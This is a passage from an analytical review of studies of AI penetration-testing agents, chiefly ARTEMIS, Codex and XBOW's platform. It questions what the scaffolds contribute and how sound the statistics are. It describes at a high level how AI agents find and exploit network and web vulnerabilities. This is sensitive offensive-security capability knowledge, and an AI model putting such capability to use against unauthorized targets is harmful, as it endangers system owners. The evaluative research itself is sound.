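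A fairer plain agent would be Codex run by a short program, with no security knowledge, that restarts it whenever it stops, gives it a summary of its findings and tells it to look for something else. If this agent did as well as ARTEMIS, ARTEMIS's advantage would come from persistence. If it did much worse, the supervisor, the task list or the specialized instructions must have contributed. Lin and colleagues leave tests of different architectures to future work.

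Lin and colleagues do offer one control, from the single-target challenges in Cybench. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them and CyAgent with GPT-5 solved 45.9%, which match 18 and 17 of 37 challenges. They attribute the difference to chance, and think ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge but mainly helps a model plan and keep going in a complicated environment. The result fits that view, but it would fit equally well if only persistence mattered, because a single challenge also leaves little use for a ten-hour run.

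### Pointing ARTEMIS at what it missed

Lin and colleagues then picked four vulnerabilities that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints at five levels of detail, the least detailed being only the machine's name, and allowed up to two hours per trial.

| Hint | Targets found (of 4) | Reports submitted |
|---|---|---|
| High detail | 3 | 4 |
| Medium detail | 2 | 4 |
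| Low detail | 2 | 7 |
| Informational only | 0 | 10 |
| Machine only | 1 | 10 |

ARTEMIS found every target in at least one trial. Lin and colleagues conclude that it has more trouble recognizing a vulnerability than exploiting one, much as Bouchari and colleagues concluded from web challenges. The scores from the main test partly support this, since ARTEMIS exploited four of its six valid findings. However, a trial counted as a success if the agent found the target, so the trials don't directly measure exploitation. Each result also comes from a single attempt, and the results are inconsistent. ARTEMIS found an unprotected remote console when told only which machine to test, but missed it when given the most detailed hint.

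When ARTEMIS was given only a machine name, it no longer had to choose among 8,000 hosts, but it still missed three of the four targets. Much of its difficulty was therefore in examining one machine thoroughly, which a better plan for covering the network would not have fixed. It submitted ten reports in those trials, mostly of minor problems. Lin and colleagues think it tends to report the first thing it finds and move on, whereas the best professionals used one finding to reach the next.

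In the main test, ARTEMIS inspected a remote console and reported two minor configuration errors, but missed that anyone could use the console to control a Windows computer. Eight of the ten professionals noticed this. They could see the console in a browser, while ARTEMIS could not operate a graphical interface. A tool for doing so might have helped ARTEMIS more than a change to its supervisor.

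Lin and colleagues tested only ARTEMIS in these trials. Running Codex as well would have shown whether the supervisor helps once an agent knows where to look.

### One network, and models from 2025

Each agent configuration had one scored run on one network, so chance could easily explain a difference between six findings and four. If findings turn up independently and an agent averages five per run, two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about three. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are too small for meaningful statistical tests.

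ARTEMIS may also have had the advantage of being adjusted to this network before the researchers compared it with unmodified agents. According to an appendix, they compared its behavior on the network with that of Professional 2 and used the analysis to design a second version of the scaffold. It's unclear which version produced the published scores.

The models are now old, and ordinary coding agents have become more persistent. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a session in which Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, worked for about 25 hours without interruption to build a design tool. This is a developer's account of one successful session, but a plain agent that can work that long no longer needs ARTEMIS just to get past the first 20 minutes. AISI's network tests also suggest that agents have become more persistent, since models kept making progress to the end of a large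 budget.

A programming job is easier to continue than a penetration test, though, because its specification lists what is still missing, while a tester never knows how many vulnerabilities remain. A long run also doesn't guarantee a result. In a test described by PentesterLab (2026), an autonomous agent called Strix searched a network-management program for almost 12 hours and missed a previously unpublished flaw. PentesterLab argues that most of the work needed to turn a model into a useful security researcher, including persistence and checking findings, still lies outside the model.

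### XBOW's claim about GPT-5

XBOW, the company behind the web benchmark, makes a stronger case for scaffolds on live targets. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, De Moor and Ziegler (2025) report that OpenAI found GPT-5 about as good at hacking challenges as its predecessor o3 and unable to complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Inside XBOW's platform, by contrast, they report that GPT-5 raised the score on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79% and broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

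The platform has a coordinator, agents that specialize in types of vulnerability, tools designed for language models and programs that validate each exploit. De Moor and Ziegler credit it with bringing out abilities that GPT-5 doesn't show on its own. But the 55% came from the same platform running a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models, so the 24-point gain measures the effect of changing the model. OpenAI's tests used different tasks, and XBOW published no score for a plain GPT-5 agent. XBOW also sells the platform, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

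Its account of earlier reasoning models is more surprising because it runs against the company's sales pitch for new models. De Moor and Ziegler write that the first reasoning models did worse in the platform than models without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 once reasoned for many minutes before sending the website a single request, then wrote an elaborate attack on pages that didn't exist. They say that reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 slightly and that GPT-5 combined it well with exploration. If they are right, a model needed more than reasoning training to hack well, even inside a specialized scaffold, because it also had to learn when to stop reasoning and explore the site.

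XBOW's later results don't suggest that its platform has become more or less useful. In *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, Ford (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 missed 75% fewer vulnerabilities than GPT-5 on another internal benchmark. When Dhakal and colleagues switched plain Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, failures on the public XBOW benchmark fell by 76%. The two figures come from different tasks, and XBOW has still not published the plain agent's score on its own tasks. If the tasks were the same, the platform would be removing almost the same share of the plain agent's failures with GPT-5.5 as with GPT-5.
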